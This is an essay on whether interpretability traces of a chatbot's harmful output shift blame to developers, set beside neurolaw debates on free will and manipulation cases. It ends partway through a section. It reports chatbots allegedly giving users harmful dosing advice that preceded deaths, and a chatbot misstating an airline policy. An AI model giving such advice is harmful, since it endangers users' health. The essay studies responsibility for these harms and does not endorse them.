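# Does a Mechanistic Explanation of Harmful AI Behavior Shift Responsibility to Its Developers?

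## What is being explained, and who might be responsible

A mechanistic explanation of an AI system's behavior describes the internal parts that produce the behavior and how they interact. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of an AI model represent and how they cause its outputs, can now partially explain some outputs of commercial chatbots. When an output has harmed someone, people have to decide how such an explanation affects who is to blame and who should pay. The explanation may seem to implicate the developer, the company that trained the model, because the developer made the system being explained. Lawyers and philosophers already debate whether a causal account of an offender's brain excuses the offender, although in that case no company made the brain.

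### A wrong dose

Suppose a woman with arthritis takes a drug that is safe once a week but poisonous once a day. She has lost the leaflet, so she asks the health chatbot in her pharmacy's app how often to take the tablets. It tells her to take one every day. She does, and nine days later she is in the hospital. Three parties are involved: the developer that trained the model, the pharmacy chain that offers it in an app (the deployer), and the woman herself (the user). Researchers then examine the model and find that a pattern of internal activity was strong just before it gave its answer. In other texts, this pattern accompanies instructions to take a medicine daily. When the researchers suppress the pattern and ask the same question again, the model answers "once a week."

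The woman is fictional, but courts already have similar complaints before them. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their allegation that the chatbot gave their son dosing advice in the manner of a doctor and encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects. OpenAI replied that the exchanges took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. In October the family of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, brought a second suit. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off her seizure medication in about 25 days and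 later sped it up. In the press accounts, both families base their claims on what the chatbot told the user and how the company designed it, without relying on a trace of the model's internals. The dosage case adds that trace to see what difference it makes.

### Networks, training and tracing

The model behind such a chatbot is a neural network. It converts the user's words into numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and then scores every word that might come next. The scores depend on the network's multipliers, called parameters. A large model has billions of them. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In the first stage, pretraining, the examples come from a vast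 body of text, and the task is to predict the next word. In the second, fine-tuning, they come from sample conversations and ratings that the developer selects to make the answers useful and safe.

The developer designs the training procedure, and the procedure produces the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook describe an image-classifying network in which some 50,000 parameters had come to work together as a curve detector, though nobody had specified one. They write that trained components take on specialized roles that programmers do not usually anticipate.

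Researchers trace a model's output by finding the internal patterns that led to it, then altering those patterns to check whether the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances." The question never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but several features (internal patterns that represent a recognizable concept) normally associated with that word were active. The researchers' map of the model's computation led from the symptoms through those features to the answer. When they suppressed the features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits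 a gallbladder disorder, the rival diagnosis that the model had also represented.

The suppression matters because Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and backs its causal claims with interventions of this sort. They also warn that changing a behavior by intervening is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns a single behavior over a single range of examples. In the dosage case, then, the researchers have good evidence that the daily-dosing feature helped cause this answer to this kind of question. They have not shown that it was the whole cause, or that it causes the chatbot's mistakes about other drugs. They were lucky to get that far, since Lindsey and colleagues reached a satisfying account for only about a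 quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How the mechanism worked and where it came from

The trace explains why the model, as it stood that day, gave the wrong dose. It doesn't explain why the model had a daily-dosing feature strong enough to determine its answer. That requires a training-history explanation, which describes how data, rewards and design choices gave the model this mechanism. People easily conflate the two because "the model got it wrong because of how it was trained" sounds like a single explanation.

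Lindsey and colleagues give both a mechanistic and a historical explanation of one ordinary failure. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. In their mechanistic account, a set of "can't answer" features is active by default, features for familiar names switch them off, and Karpathy's name was familiar enough to do so even though the model could not answer correctly. (When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiar-name features, the model eventually declined to answer.) Their historical account, the only one of the two that mentions anything Anthropic did, is that pretraining rewards a plausible guess and fine-tuning then trains the model not to guess, evidently with incomplete success.

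Researchers use separate tools to trace how a model produces a behavior and to find where in training the behavior came from. Training-data attribution, a family of methods for finding the examples that most influenced a behavior, explains the behavior entirely by the data and leaves out the model's computation, so Barez and colleagues do not class it as mechanistic. They report that researchers increasingly combine the two, using a trace to suggest where a behavior came from and then searching the training data to check. But according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic research has mostly described what trained networks have learned, with less work on how and why those mechanisms form. In a dispute over harm, there may well be a trace of how the model produced the behavior but no account of how training led to it.

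That would be a serious gap, as three versions of the dosage case show. In the first, the developer fine-tuned the model on questions about medicines that people nearly always take daily, saw in its own tests that the model got weekly drugs wrong, and released it anyway. In the second, the developer included plenty of weekly drugs and tested them carefully, and the error survived only for one rare phrasing that the woman happened to use. In the third, the developer's model gave the right answer until the pharmacy chain trained it further on its own leaflets. Researchers could find the same feature, with the same effect on the woman's question, in all three. A reader who had only their trace could not tell which company had done what, or whether either had been careless. The trace describes the trained model, so the reader would also need the training history to learn what the developer chose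 to do.

Even a full history does not supply everything needed to assign responsibility. Some of it is nobody's choice in any useful sense, such as the parameters' random starting values or the habits of strangers whose writing ended up in the data. Kästner and Crook say that the people who build AI systems have "exhaustive knowledge" of the architecture, the learning algorithm, the objective and the training data. Developers do seem to have access to all of these, but "exhaustive knowledge" seems too strong, since nobody has read a training set of that size. Some of what a developer does also leaves no mark on the parameters. Nelson's parents accuse OpenAI of skipping safety tests and failing to warn users, and even a complete examination of the network would not show either.

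### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" also has several senses that are easily confused. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In the broadest sense, causal responsibility, a party is responsible if it contributed to the outcome, even if it was not the only cause or the main one. The paper suggests testing whether the contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the developer, the pharmacy chain and the woman are all causally responsible for the overdose, and so is whatever made her lose the leaflet.

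Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism. According to Porter and colleagues, a party is blameworthy for an outcome if it was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. They allow that institutions can meet these conditions, so it makes sense to blame a company. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and the relevant law sets its conditions. In their scheme, blame and liability both require causation, but causation alone is not enough for either.

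The three come apart in practice:

- A stranger whose accurate post about a once-a-day vitamin was among the training texts that formed the daily-dosing feature is causally responsible for the wrong answer, and neither blameworthy nor liable.
- A developer that releases the chatbot knowing it confuses weekly and daily drugs is blameworthy for the release even if pharmacists happen to catch every error, in which case nobody has an injury to claim for.
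- A company that sells a product with a defect no reasonable inspection would have caught can be liable for the injury without being blameworthy.

Liability for injuries like the woman's falls mostly under tort law, which covers acts and omissions that the law recognizes as harming people or property. One of the two tort rules that matter most here is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Causation normally means that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023).

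Under strict product liability, an injured person generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was already defective at that point, and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service explains that the person does not have to prove the seller was negligent. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is disputed, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida treated one as a product and let strict liability claims against its maker, Character Technologies, go forward.

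### Where an explanation could move responsibility

Before anyone examines the model's internals, the easiest explanation for the overdose is that the AI made a mistake. A mechanistic explanation could shift responsibility to the developer. Combined with a training history, the trace can support a more specific claim, such as that the daily-dosing feature dominated because the developer's fine-tuning data contained almost no weekly drugs. This links the overdose to a decision that people made, but it is still only a causal claim, and whether blame or liability follows depends on the further conditions.

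Other findings would shift responsibility from the developer to the deployer or the user. For example, the daily-dosing feature might determine the answer only when the pharmacy chain's standing instruction to keep answers short applies, or only when the user misspells the drug's name. Porter and colleagues are wary of shifting responsibility this way, because the person nearest to an accident tends to take blame that belongs to those further removed from it. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the safety driver was negligent, but note that she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. A patient who followed a chatbot's instructions could be blamed in the same way, as the last person who could have prevented the harm.

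Responsibility could also shift to the model itself. A detailed account of a model's inner steps can make it look like an agent with its own reasons, and at least one company has tried to hold its chatbot responsible. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline required the request beforehand. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill to rule out this defense, and knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. Porter and colleagues would also reject the defense, on the grounds that no legal system treats an AI system as a person and that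 such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. In practice, a chatbot also has no money to compensate anyone.

California has since enacted the rule. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Business groups had objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In California, a company could therefore still try to use a trace to blame the pharmacy chain or the patient, but not the model.

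Finally, the explanation might not shift responsibility at all. That could be harmless if everyone already agrees that the developer released the chatbot without testing it on weekly drugs, since learning which feature misfired may not change who should pay. It is more worrying if the result is a responsibility gap, a supposed situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. A trace might seem to open such a gap, because the developer could argue that blame requires foresight and that no employee designed the daily-dosing feature or knew it existed. That may be true of the feature, given how training works, but the developer has to foresee only the kind of harm, in this case a patient taking the wrong dose because a chatbot told her to. Insurance Journal cites OpenAI's own figure, from January 2026, of 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health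 care, so a developer has good reason to expect questions about doses even if it knows nothing about the features in its model.

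## Whether a causal account of the brain excuses the offender

Criminal defendants can also point to a mechanism that they did not design. Suppose a neuroscientist traces a killing to activity in the killer's brain, and traces the state of that brain to his genes and a violent childhood. He chose neither, so it may seem unfair to punish him for the result. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, predict that people will come to see all offenders this way, and they think this view is correct. Their main opponent is Stephen Morse, a professor of law and psychology, who thinks such arguments confuse explaining an act with excusing it.

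### Two reasons to punish

The dispute depends on why a state may punish anyone. On the retributive view, the state may punish people who commit crimes because they deserve to suffer in proportion to their wickedness. On the consequentialist view, only the good effects of punishment justify it, chiefly deterring others and confining dangerous people. A retributivist therefore has a reason to punish a dying murderer in secret, but a consequentialist doesn't, because a secret punishment would deter nobody and the murderer is already unable to hurt anyone again.

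Critics often object that consequentialism would let a state frame an innocent man, or execute people for parking violations, if that deterred enough crime. Greene and Cohen answer that such policies would leave everyone in fear and require more deception than a free society could keep up. That is probably reason enough to reject the policies, but most people think framing the innocent is wrong even when it deters crime. Greene and Cohen concede that consequentialism fails to capture this intuition, but they argue that the intuition rests on a false picture of human action.

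Determinism is the thesis that the laws of physics and the past state of the world fix everything that happens, including what people decide. Hard determinists accept this and conclude that nobody has free will. Libertarians (the name has nothing to do with the political movement) think that people do have free will and that determinism must therefore be false. Compatibilists think that determinism and free will can both be true. On their view, a person acts freely if he acts for his own reasons and his mind is working properly, even if physics and history determined what those reasons would be. Most philosophers and legal theorists are compatibilists. Greene and Cohen dismiss libertarianism and point out that quantum physics does not help it, since a decision that depended on a random subatomic event would be random rather than free.

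### Greene and Cohen's argument

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The criminal law requires only that an offender have a general capacity for rational choice. Neuroscience is very unlikely to show that people in general lack this capacity, so it does not threaten the law as written.
2. The law's legitimacy also depends on its matching people's sense of justice, and that sense is largely retributive.
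3. People think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer because they believe, often without noticing it, in a will that stands outside the chain of physical causes.
4. No such will exists. Decisions are physical events in the brain, and they result from genes, upbringing and circumstances that the person did not ultimately control.
5. Philosophers have said this for centuries and convinced few people. Neuroscience will convince many more by showing them the mechanism in detail.
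6. As people stop believing in that kind of will, they will stop believing in retribution. Punishment justified by its results doesn't depend on the belief, so the law should adopt it, and probably will.

The "nothing" in their title refers to legal doctrine. Courts can still ask whether a defendant could reason, and a brain scan is at most a new kind of evidence. The "everything" refers to the change they expect neuroscience to make in the public's moral beliefs and, through those beliefs, in the purpose of punishment.

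Greene and Cohen base their claim that people believe in an uncaused will partly on how people talk. Jurors and experts ask whether it was really him or his upbringing, him or his brain, as though "him" were something separate from both. They quote Jonathan Pincus, an expert on violent crime, who compared the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra that might play the piece badly. Greene and Cohen think there is no composer apart from the orchestra. They also rely on a thought experiment about "Mr. Puppet," a murderer whose genes and upbringing scientists arranged to produce a criminal. *Modern Incompatibilism* (2020), a philosophy course guide from Pomona College, treats this thought experiment as their main argument and finds no other in the paper that would show that ordinary people are incompatibilists, who think free will and determinism cannot both be true.

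Greene and Cohen give a psychological explanation of why detail should matter. Viewers of a 1944 film in which a large triangle and two smaller shapes move around can't help seeing the shapes as characters with motives, and some call the large triangle a bully. Greene and Cohen infer that people have one mental system for making sense of objects and another for minds, and that people blame only what they see as a mind. They think people also assume that a mind causes things without itself being caused. So, on their account, people who are shown the physical causes of an act vividly enough stop seeing a mind and feel less urge to blame.

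"For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything" describes an imaginary film of your brain choosing between soup and salad. The neurons that favor soup are red, those that favor salad are blue, and the film is slow enough for you to see how the blue ones determine your choice. The paper predicts that jurors who grew up with such films would see no point in asking whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage could have done otherwise, but would still convict him for practical reasons.

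### Morse's reply

Morse had taken his position before Greene and Cohen wrote, and they quote him at length. He sets it out most directly in *Brain Overclaim Syndrome and Criminal Responsibility* (2006). Like them, he is a materialist who believes that physical events in the brain produce all mental activity and behavior. But he argues that if causation excused people, it would excuse everyone, because every act has causes. Courts hold some people responsible and excuse others, so they must be relying on some other difference. Morse uses the term "fundamental psycholegal error" for the belief that causation in itself excuses, whether the cause is neurological, psychological or astrological.

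To convict someone, a prosecutor normally has to show that the person acted intentionally while reasonably conscious, and with the mental state that the definition of the crime requires, such as purpose or recklessness. The defendant may still have an excuse. Morse recognizes two main kinds, which are a lack of rational capacity, as in insanity, and compulsion, where someone faces a choice so hard that nobody could fairly expect him to obey the law, as when a man with a gun orders him to break it. Every act has causes, but very few are compelled in this sense, so "he couldn't help it" does not follow from "his brain caused it," though people often infer one from the other. Morse (2007) also points out that no doctrine of civil or criminal law makes the presence or absence of free will a criterion.

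Brain science therefore has a supporting role. If a man attacked someone soon after a blow to the head, and witnesses cannot tell whether he was conscious, a neurologist might help the court decide. Neuroscience might occasionally reveal that a defendant who looked wide awake was sleepwalking. Both findings matter as evidence about consciousness, which already affects legal responsibility. When a person's conduct clearly supports one conclusion and the brain evidence supports the opposite, Morse would usually rely on the conduct.

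In a paper written as a mock medical diagnosis, Morse uses the name "Brain Overclaim Syndrome" for the habit of drawing conclusions about responsibility that neuroscience cannot support. His example is *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 case in which the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people who had killed at 16 or 17. Opponents of these executions told the Court that adolescents' nerve fibers are not yet fully insulated. Morse, who himself opposes the death penalty, thought this added very little. Behavioral studies had already shown that adolescents are more impulsive than adults and judge risks worse, which bears on their capacity for rationality. Their impulsiveness would have mattered even if their brains had looked just like adults', and the state of their nerve fibers would have been irrelevant without a difference in behavior. The Court's opinion cited behavioral research but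 none of the work on nerve fibers.

Greene and Cohen agree with Morse about this. They criticize two advocates of leniency for adolescents, Laurence Steinberg and Elizabeth Scott, for adding superfluous neuroscience to a sound argument about behavior. Morse considers this a mistake that better reasoning would correct, but Greene and Cohen see it as evidence of what people really care about. They think brain evidence appeals to Steinberg and Scott because it lets people blame the brain instead of the adolescent.

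### Two killers

Morse's reply is easiest to test on two hypothetical killings. Two men each plan to kill a neighbor and do it. One is sober and clear-headed, and wants to end a quarrel over a fence. The other is psychotic and believes that God has ordered the killing. If neuroscientists could explain both killings completely, from the men's childhoods to their fingers on the trigger, neither explanation would leave room for an uncaused will. If having a cause were enough to excuse an act, both men would be excused, yet most people would punish the first and send the second to a hospital.

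The psychotic man probably did intend to kill. Mental illness rarely keeps someone from forming an intention, as Morse explains in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability* (2021). Andrea Yates, a Texas woman who drowned her five children, planned the killings carefully. She intended to kill them because her illness made her believe that they would otherwise suffer in hell for eternity. Her insanity defense succeeded because she did not understand that the killings were wrong.

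Both men meant to kill, and their acts were equally caused, but only the sober man could recognize a reason not to kill. He could understand that a fence is not worth a life, whereas the psychotic man could not see that the command was a delusion. Morse would still hold the sober man responsible if a brain scan revealed a tumor that left his reasoning intact, and would still excuse the psychotic man if his scan looked normal.

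Greene and Cohen would treat the two men in much the same way, but for a different reason. They want to keep the excuses of infancy, insanity and duress because the threat of punishment can't deter people in those conditions. This seems a weaker protection than Morse's, which is that the psychotic killer doesn't deserve punishment. Punishing the insane might still deter sane people who hope to fake insanity, and a strict consequentialist would have to count that as a reason to do it.

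However, the two cases show only how courts separate offenders once they have assumed that some people are responsible, not that the sober man deserves to suffer. A hard determinist could accept the separation and still say that neither man deserves to suffer, since one needs treatment and the other needs deterring. Morse acknowledges this challenge, which he calls "external" because it rejects responsibility altogether. An "internal" challenge takes responsibility for granted and disputes who has it. He objects to mixing the two. A defense lawyer can't argue that genes determined her client's behavior and leave everyone else responsible for theirs, because determinism, if true, applies to the prosecutor and the judge as well.

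### Sapolsky and Mitchell

The external challenge reached a wide audience in 2023 with the book *Determined*, in which the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody is responsible for anything. That year Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, defended free will in *Free Agents*. The two debated each other in a July 2025 symposium in the philosophy journal *Teorema*.

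Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, objects to the idea that a brain arrives at each decision with the weight of every consideration already set. He compares it to expecting a constitution, a body of statutes and a pile of precedents to calculate the right sentence without a judge. There are too many possible situations for a person's past to have fixed the weights for all of them, so people have to work out what matters as they go. The brain's components are also noisy, so its earlier state does not determine the outcome. People can also partly shape what they become, for instance by practicing self-control. Mitchell thinks Sapolsky argues in a circle when he denies that we are free now on the ground that we were never free before.

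*In defense of our lives as biological machines* (Sapolsky, 2025) concedes that the Big Bang did not settle the future, and that people often choose without coercion and with a fair idea of the consequences. Someone who wants chocolate ice cream can order it, but he can't choose to have become a person who wants chocolate. What he wants depends on his stress hormones that day, his upbringing and his genes. Sapolsky thinks that where an intention came from matters far more than the freedom to act on it.

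Sapolsky answers the point about judges by saying that brains handle new situations by sorting them into categories that come from the person's history. He replies similarly about self-improvement, using the example of three people who see a film about the Rwandan genocide. One is so moved that she resolves to read about it, which changes her further, while another remembers only that the theater was hot. Sapolsky thinks their earlier lives explain the difference. He answers the charge of circularity by saying that Mitchell's account is also circular, because it attributes free choices to a character formed by earlier free choices.

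Neither seems to have the advantage on that last point. Mitchell's appeal to noise is weak by itself, since noise in a killer's neurons would give the killer no more control over what he did. Mitchell's better argument is that weighing things up is something a person does. But he also concedes that nobody acts free of all prior causes, and calls the idea of doing so incoherent. Given that concession and Sapolsky's about choice, the main remaining question is whether a limited part in forming your own character is enough to make you deserve blame.

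Carle and White, a law professor and a neuroscientist, had already reviewed both books from a legal point of view in *Free Agents vs. Determined* (2024), and they side with Morse. They argue that the law need only assume that most people can weigh options and act for reasons, and that it can leave determinism to philosophers because science can't currently prove or disprove it. They admit that defining agency as whatever the law needs is somewhat circular, but defend the definition on practical grounds.

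They are more damaging to Sapolsky's proposed replacement for punishment, a form of quarantine that would restrain dangerous people as little as public safety allows. Quarantine would require predicting who is dangerous, and the factors that best predict violent crime include youth, mental disorder, unemployment and living in a poor neighborhood. Youth and mental illness are also reasons to blame an offender less. A court that stopped considering blame might therefore lock up some of the people it now treats leniently for longer, while leaving free a fraudster like Bernie Madoff, who posed no threat of violence. This is a serious problem for quarantine, but it doesn't count against the claim that nobody deserves to suffer. Greene and Cohen would still have a reason to punish Madoff, because punishing him might deter other fraudsters.

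### Facts and desert

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Greene and Cohen call their forecast about moral beliefs an empirical prediction that may turn out wrong. It assumes that people see causes as a threat to free will, and there is some evidence that they don't. Sapolsky describes an experiment by Andrew Vonasch, Scott Danielson and Alfred Mele, who gave people scenarios in which genes, neurons, cultural norms or existing tastes influenced someone's behavior. Between 79 and 92 percent still saw free will. Most saw none in a further scenario, where a drug and a brain implant controlled the person. The experiment does not refute Greene and Cohen, because influencing a choice is less than determining it, but it suggests that people can accept considerable causal influence on behavior and still believe in free will. Sapolsky replies that popular intuition is a poor guide to whether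 free will exists. He may be right, but Greene and Cohen can't give the same reply, because their prediction is about popular intuition.

There is also a factual dispute over whether intentions cause actions at all. In *Neuroscience, Justice and the "Mental Causation" Fallacy*, Humbach (2019) argues that they almost certainly don't. He compares intentions to his watch, whose hands go round whenever the sun crosses the sky but don't move the sun. An intention, he argues, can likewise regularly precede a movement that the brain alone causes. Morse accepts that responsibility would be impossible if this were true, but sees no good evidence for it. The best-known evidence came from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who recorded electrical activity in the brain before his subjects were aware of an urge to move. Morse thinks later criticism has refuted the conclusions people drew from it. Morse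 also associates Greene and Cohen with the view that people aren't agents, which seems unfair, because they say their imaginary murderer's beliefs and desires produced his actions. Their complaint is that forces outside his control gave him those beliefs and desires.

The rest of the disagreement is about desert, and specifically whether a man who acted for his own reasons, and could have recognized better ones, deserves to suffer if he did not ultimately make himself the person he was. Morse says yes, and Greene and Cohen say no. Better brain scans would not resolve this, because they could agree about every neuron and still disagree about desert. Morse calls the opposing position "perfectly respectable" and accepts that neither science nor logic is likely to settle the matter. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to overturn practices that have developed over centuries. His opponents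 put the burden on whoever wants to treat people harshly, and he objects that this assumes the treatment is undeserved. His objection seems mistaken, because you can ask someone to justify hurting a person without assuming that he will fail. The law professor Adam Kolber (2013), in *The Neurolaw Revolution*, judged that neither side had yet defended its position persuasively, and on the question of desert that still seems right.

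Greene and Cohen concede that people will probably never entirely stop seeing one another as free. They compare this to geometry. Physicists have shown that space is curved, and engineers launching a spacecraft have to account for that, but shoppers can treat space as flat. In the same way, Greene and Cohen think, people may go on resenting a rude neighbor as if he were free, but should put the idea of freedom aside when they write criminal laws or decide whether to execute someone. Morse allows that an external argument might one day persuade people to give up criminal responsibility, but he doesn't think anyone has produced one.

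### Punishment and compensation

Greene and Cohen write about punishment, not compensation, and their argument leaves the main reasons for compensation intact. Somebody has to bear the cost of an injury, and Carle and White explain that the law starts from the idea that it should be the person who caused the harm. Making that person pay also gives others a reason to be careful. A court can apply strict liability, or decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, without settling whether anyone has free will. Morse warns that desert plays a part in civil law too, and that critics of retribution have hardly considered what would happen to contracts and torts without it. He is right that they have neglected the subject, but the argument for compensation seems to depend much less on desert than the argument for retribution does.

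On Morse's view, a causal explanation matters when it shows whether someone had the capacity to respond to reasons or acted under compulsion. On Greene and Cohen's view, it weakens the case for retribution but not the reasons for deterrence and compensation. If employees decide to release an untested chatbot, a complete causal account of their brains would not by itself excuse them on Morse's view, nor would it give Greene and Cohen a reason to exempt the company from paying compensation.

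## Whether responsibility passes to whoever built the mechanism

Genes, parents and accidents shape an offender's brain, but nobody plans the result. A company built the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot, so tracing the chatbot's wrong answer back far enough leads to decisions that people at the company made. It may seem that responsibility should then pass to those people. To argue about free will, philosophers have invented cases in which somebody deliberately builds or rewires a human being to commit a crime. These cases also show what changes when a mechanism has a maker.

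### Mr. Puppet

Greene and Cohen adapted their thought experiment from *The Boys from Brazil*, a film in which surviving Nazis raise clones of Hitler and try to reproduce his childhood, including by killing each boy's surrogate father at the right moment. In their version, a man called Mr. Puppet commits a murder when a drug deal goes bad, and the lead scientist on the project that designed him testifies for the defense. The scientist says he selected every gene in Mr. Puppet's body, chose a mother who would leave him crying for hours, and told his teachers, friends and enemies how to treat him. A few things didn't go as planned. For example, the boy began writing angry letters to his dead father earlier than intended, which the scientist now attributes to changes he made to the eighth chromosome. But the plan succeeded overall, as it has for 95 percent of the people he has designed.

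Mr. Puppet was rational when he killed, so the law would convict him, and Morse would not count the causes of his act as an excuse. Greene and Cohen think the conviction would seem unfair to people. The main difference they find between Mr. Puppet and any other murderer is that somebody planned his genes and upbringing. They consider this irrelevant to his freedom, because the forces that made him what he was would have been just as far beyond his control if nobody had directed them. They conclude that the rest of us are no freer than he is.

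In the Pomona College course, the instructor and two students suspected that people blame Mr. Puppet less because they can hold the scientist responsible instead. Ordinary criminals have no programmer, so people could excuse Mr. Puppet and still blame them. Another student asked whether anyone would blame the scientist if he had treated ten people the same way and only one had turned out badly. An AI developer's position is closer to that case than to the original story.

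Whatever Mr. Puppet deserves, the scientist looks guilty by ordinary standards. He wanted a crime, he arranged it, and he knew from his record that it would probably happen. So even if Greene and Cohen are right that the scientist's plan makes Mr. Puppet no less free, the scientist's presence matters because a court could judge his choices too.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

The philosopher Derk Pereboom has a more elaborate argument, in which a Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), set out its four cases:

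1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he will decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. The manipulators program Plum in advance, so that he grows into a man who reasons selfishly and kills White as they intend.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish society, which gives him the same tendencies, with the same result.
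4. Plum lives in an ordinary world where determinism is true. He comes to have the same tendencies and kills White, and nobody has manipulated him.

Pereboom expects people to excuse Plum when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no two neighboring cases differ in any way that matters to responsibility, so Plum should be excused in every case, including the one where he is an ordinary person. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in each case, as they do for everyone if determinism is true.

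The argument works only if Plum is still a sane man making a choice, so Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, specifies that Plum is often selfish without any help, has no wish to be rid of his desire to kill White, and would have held back if his reasons had been different. The neuroscientists give Plum exactly 15 "egoistic strength units," the minimum needed to make him kill White. If he had heard that day about an unexpectedly large raise, it would have taken 16, and White would have lived. So Plum could have resisted the urge the button gives him in some circumstances.

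In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, the manipulation happens before birth. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She assembles a fertilized egg in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will cause the event. Many people judge that Ernie isn't responsible for the action. But his egg differs from any other in that universe only in how it came to exist, and that difference seems irrelevant to whether he acts freely. It would follow that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything. Ernie is a harder case for compatibilists than the version of Plum with the button, because they can't object that Diana tampered with an existing mind.

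Some compatibilists take what philosophers call the hard line, replying that the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on what goes on in a person's head around the time he acts, wherever it came from. McKenna (2014) also takes the hard line in *Resisting the manipulation argument*. De Marco and Cyr describe how he runs Pereboom's argument backward. An open-minded person who starts with the ordinary Plum has no decisive reason to excuse him, so she should be undecided. If neighboring cases really don't differ, she should end up undecided about the button case too. Pereboom grants that he can't call people irrational for not sharing his intuitions, which seems a large concession because his argument starts from them.

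Other compatibilists take a soft line and hold that the manipulation makes a difference that ordinary causes don't. Buckareff argues this about the button in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025). John Martin Fischer is inclined to excuse Plum in that case, but not Ernie. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* he imagines that Ernie's parents, with no goddess involved, conceived him with a specific plan for what he would do 30 years later. The plan seems to have no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for doing it, so Fischer infers that Ernie is as responsible as anybody else. Greene and Cohen start from almost the same premise, that planning makes no difference, but infer that everybody is as unfree as Mr. Puppet.

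De Marco and Cyr also discuss the Pomona instructor's suspicion that anger at the manipulator distorts people's view of the victim. One way to test this is with a case that has no manipulator. In this case, a freak electromagnetic storm changes the values of Natalie, a gentle woman, while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbor and does so. Anyone who excuses her can't be doing so because somebody else is to blame.

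None of these positions implies that responsibility passes from one person to another. On the hard line, both Plum and the neuroscientists are to blame. On the soft line, only the neuroscientists are to blame. They are guilty because they chose to make a man kill, and they would be just as guilty if Plum shared the blame. If Pereboom is right and determinism is true, neither Plum nor the neuroscientists deserve blame, because factors beyond their control determined what they all did.

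### Blame for more than one person

Iago tells Othello lies about his wife, and Othello kills her. Few people who blame Othello think this excuses Iago. Blomberg defends this view in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, arguing that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free act, and thereby causes it, can be fully but not solely blameworthy for it. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that people also hold both parties responsible when one gives an order and the other carries it out. They seem to hold the first responsible because he has the relevant beliefs and intentions, and the second responsible partly because he works out when and how to act and partly because he directly causes the result.

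Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), measured blame for both parties. In their main story, a government's destruction of farm machinery and food stores leaves a city hungry, and a group of industrial workers raids a village for food and kills innocent people. Some participants read that the government had planned the whole thing to start a war, others that it had destroyed the food by accident. The workers knew nothing of any plan. In a second experiment the government always had a plan, but in one version the workers attacked a different village from the one it had in mind. Participants rated how far they agreed that each party should be blamed. The averages were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more blame:

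| What participants read | Blame for the government | Blame for the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Government planned the attack | 6.27 | 4.35 |
| Government caused the hunger by accident | 5.05 | 5.32 |
| Planned, and workers attacked the intended village | 6.05 | 3.89 |
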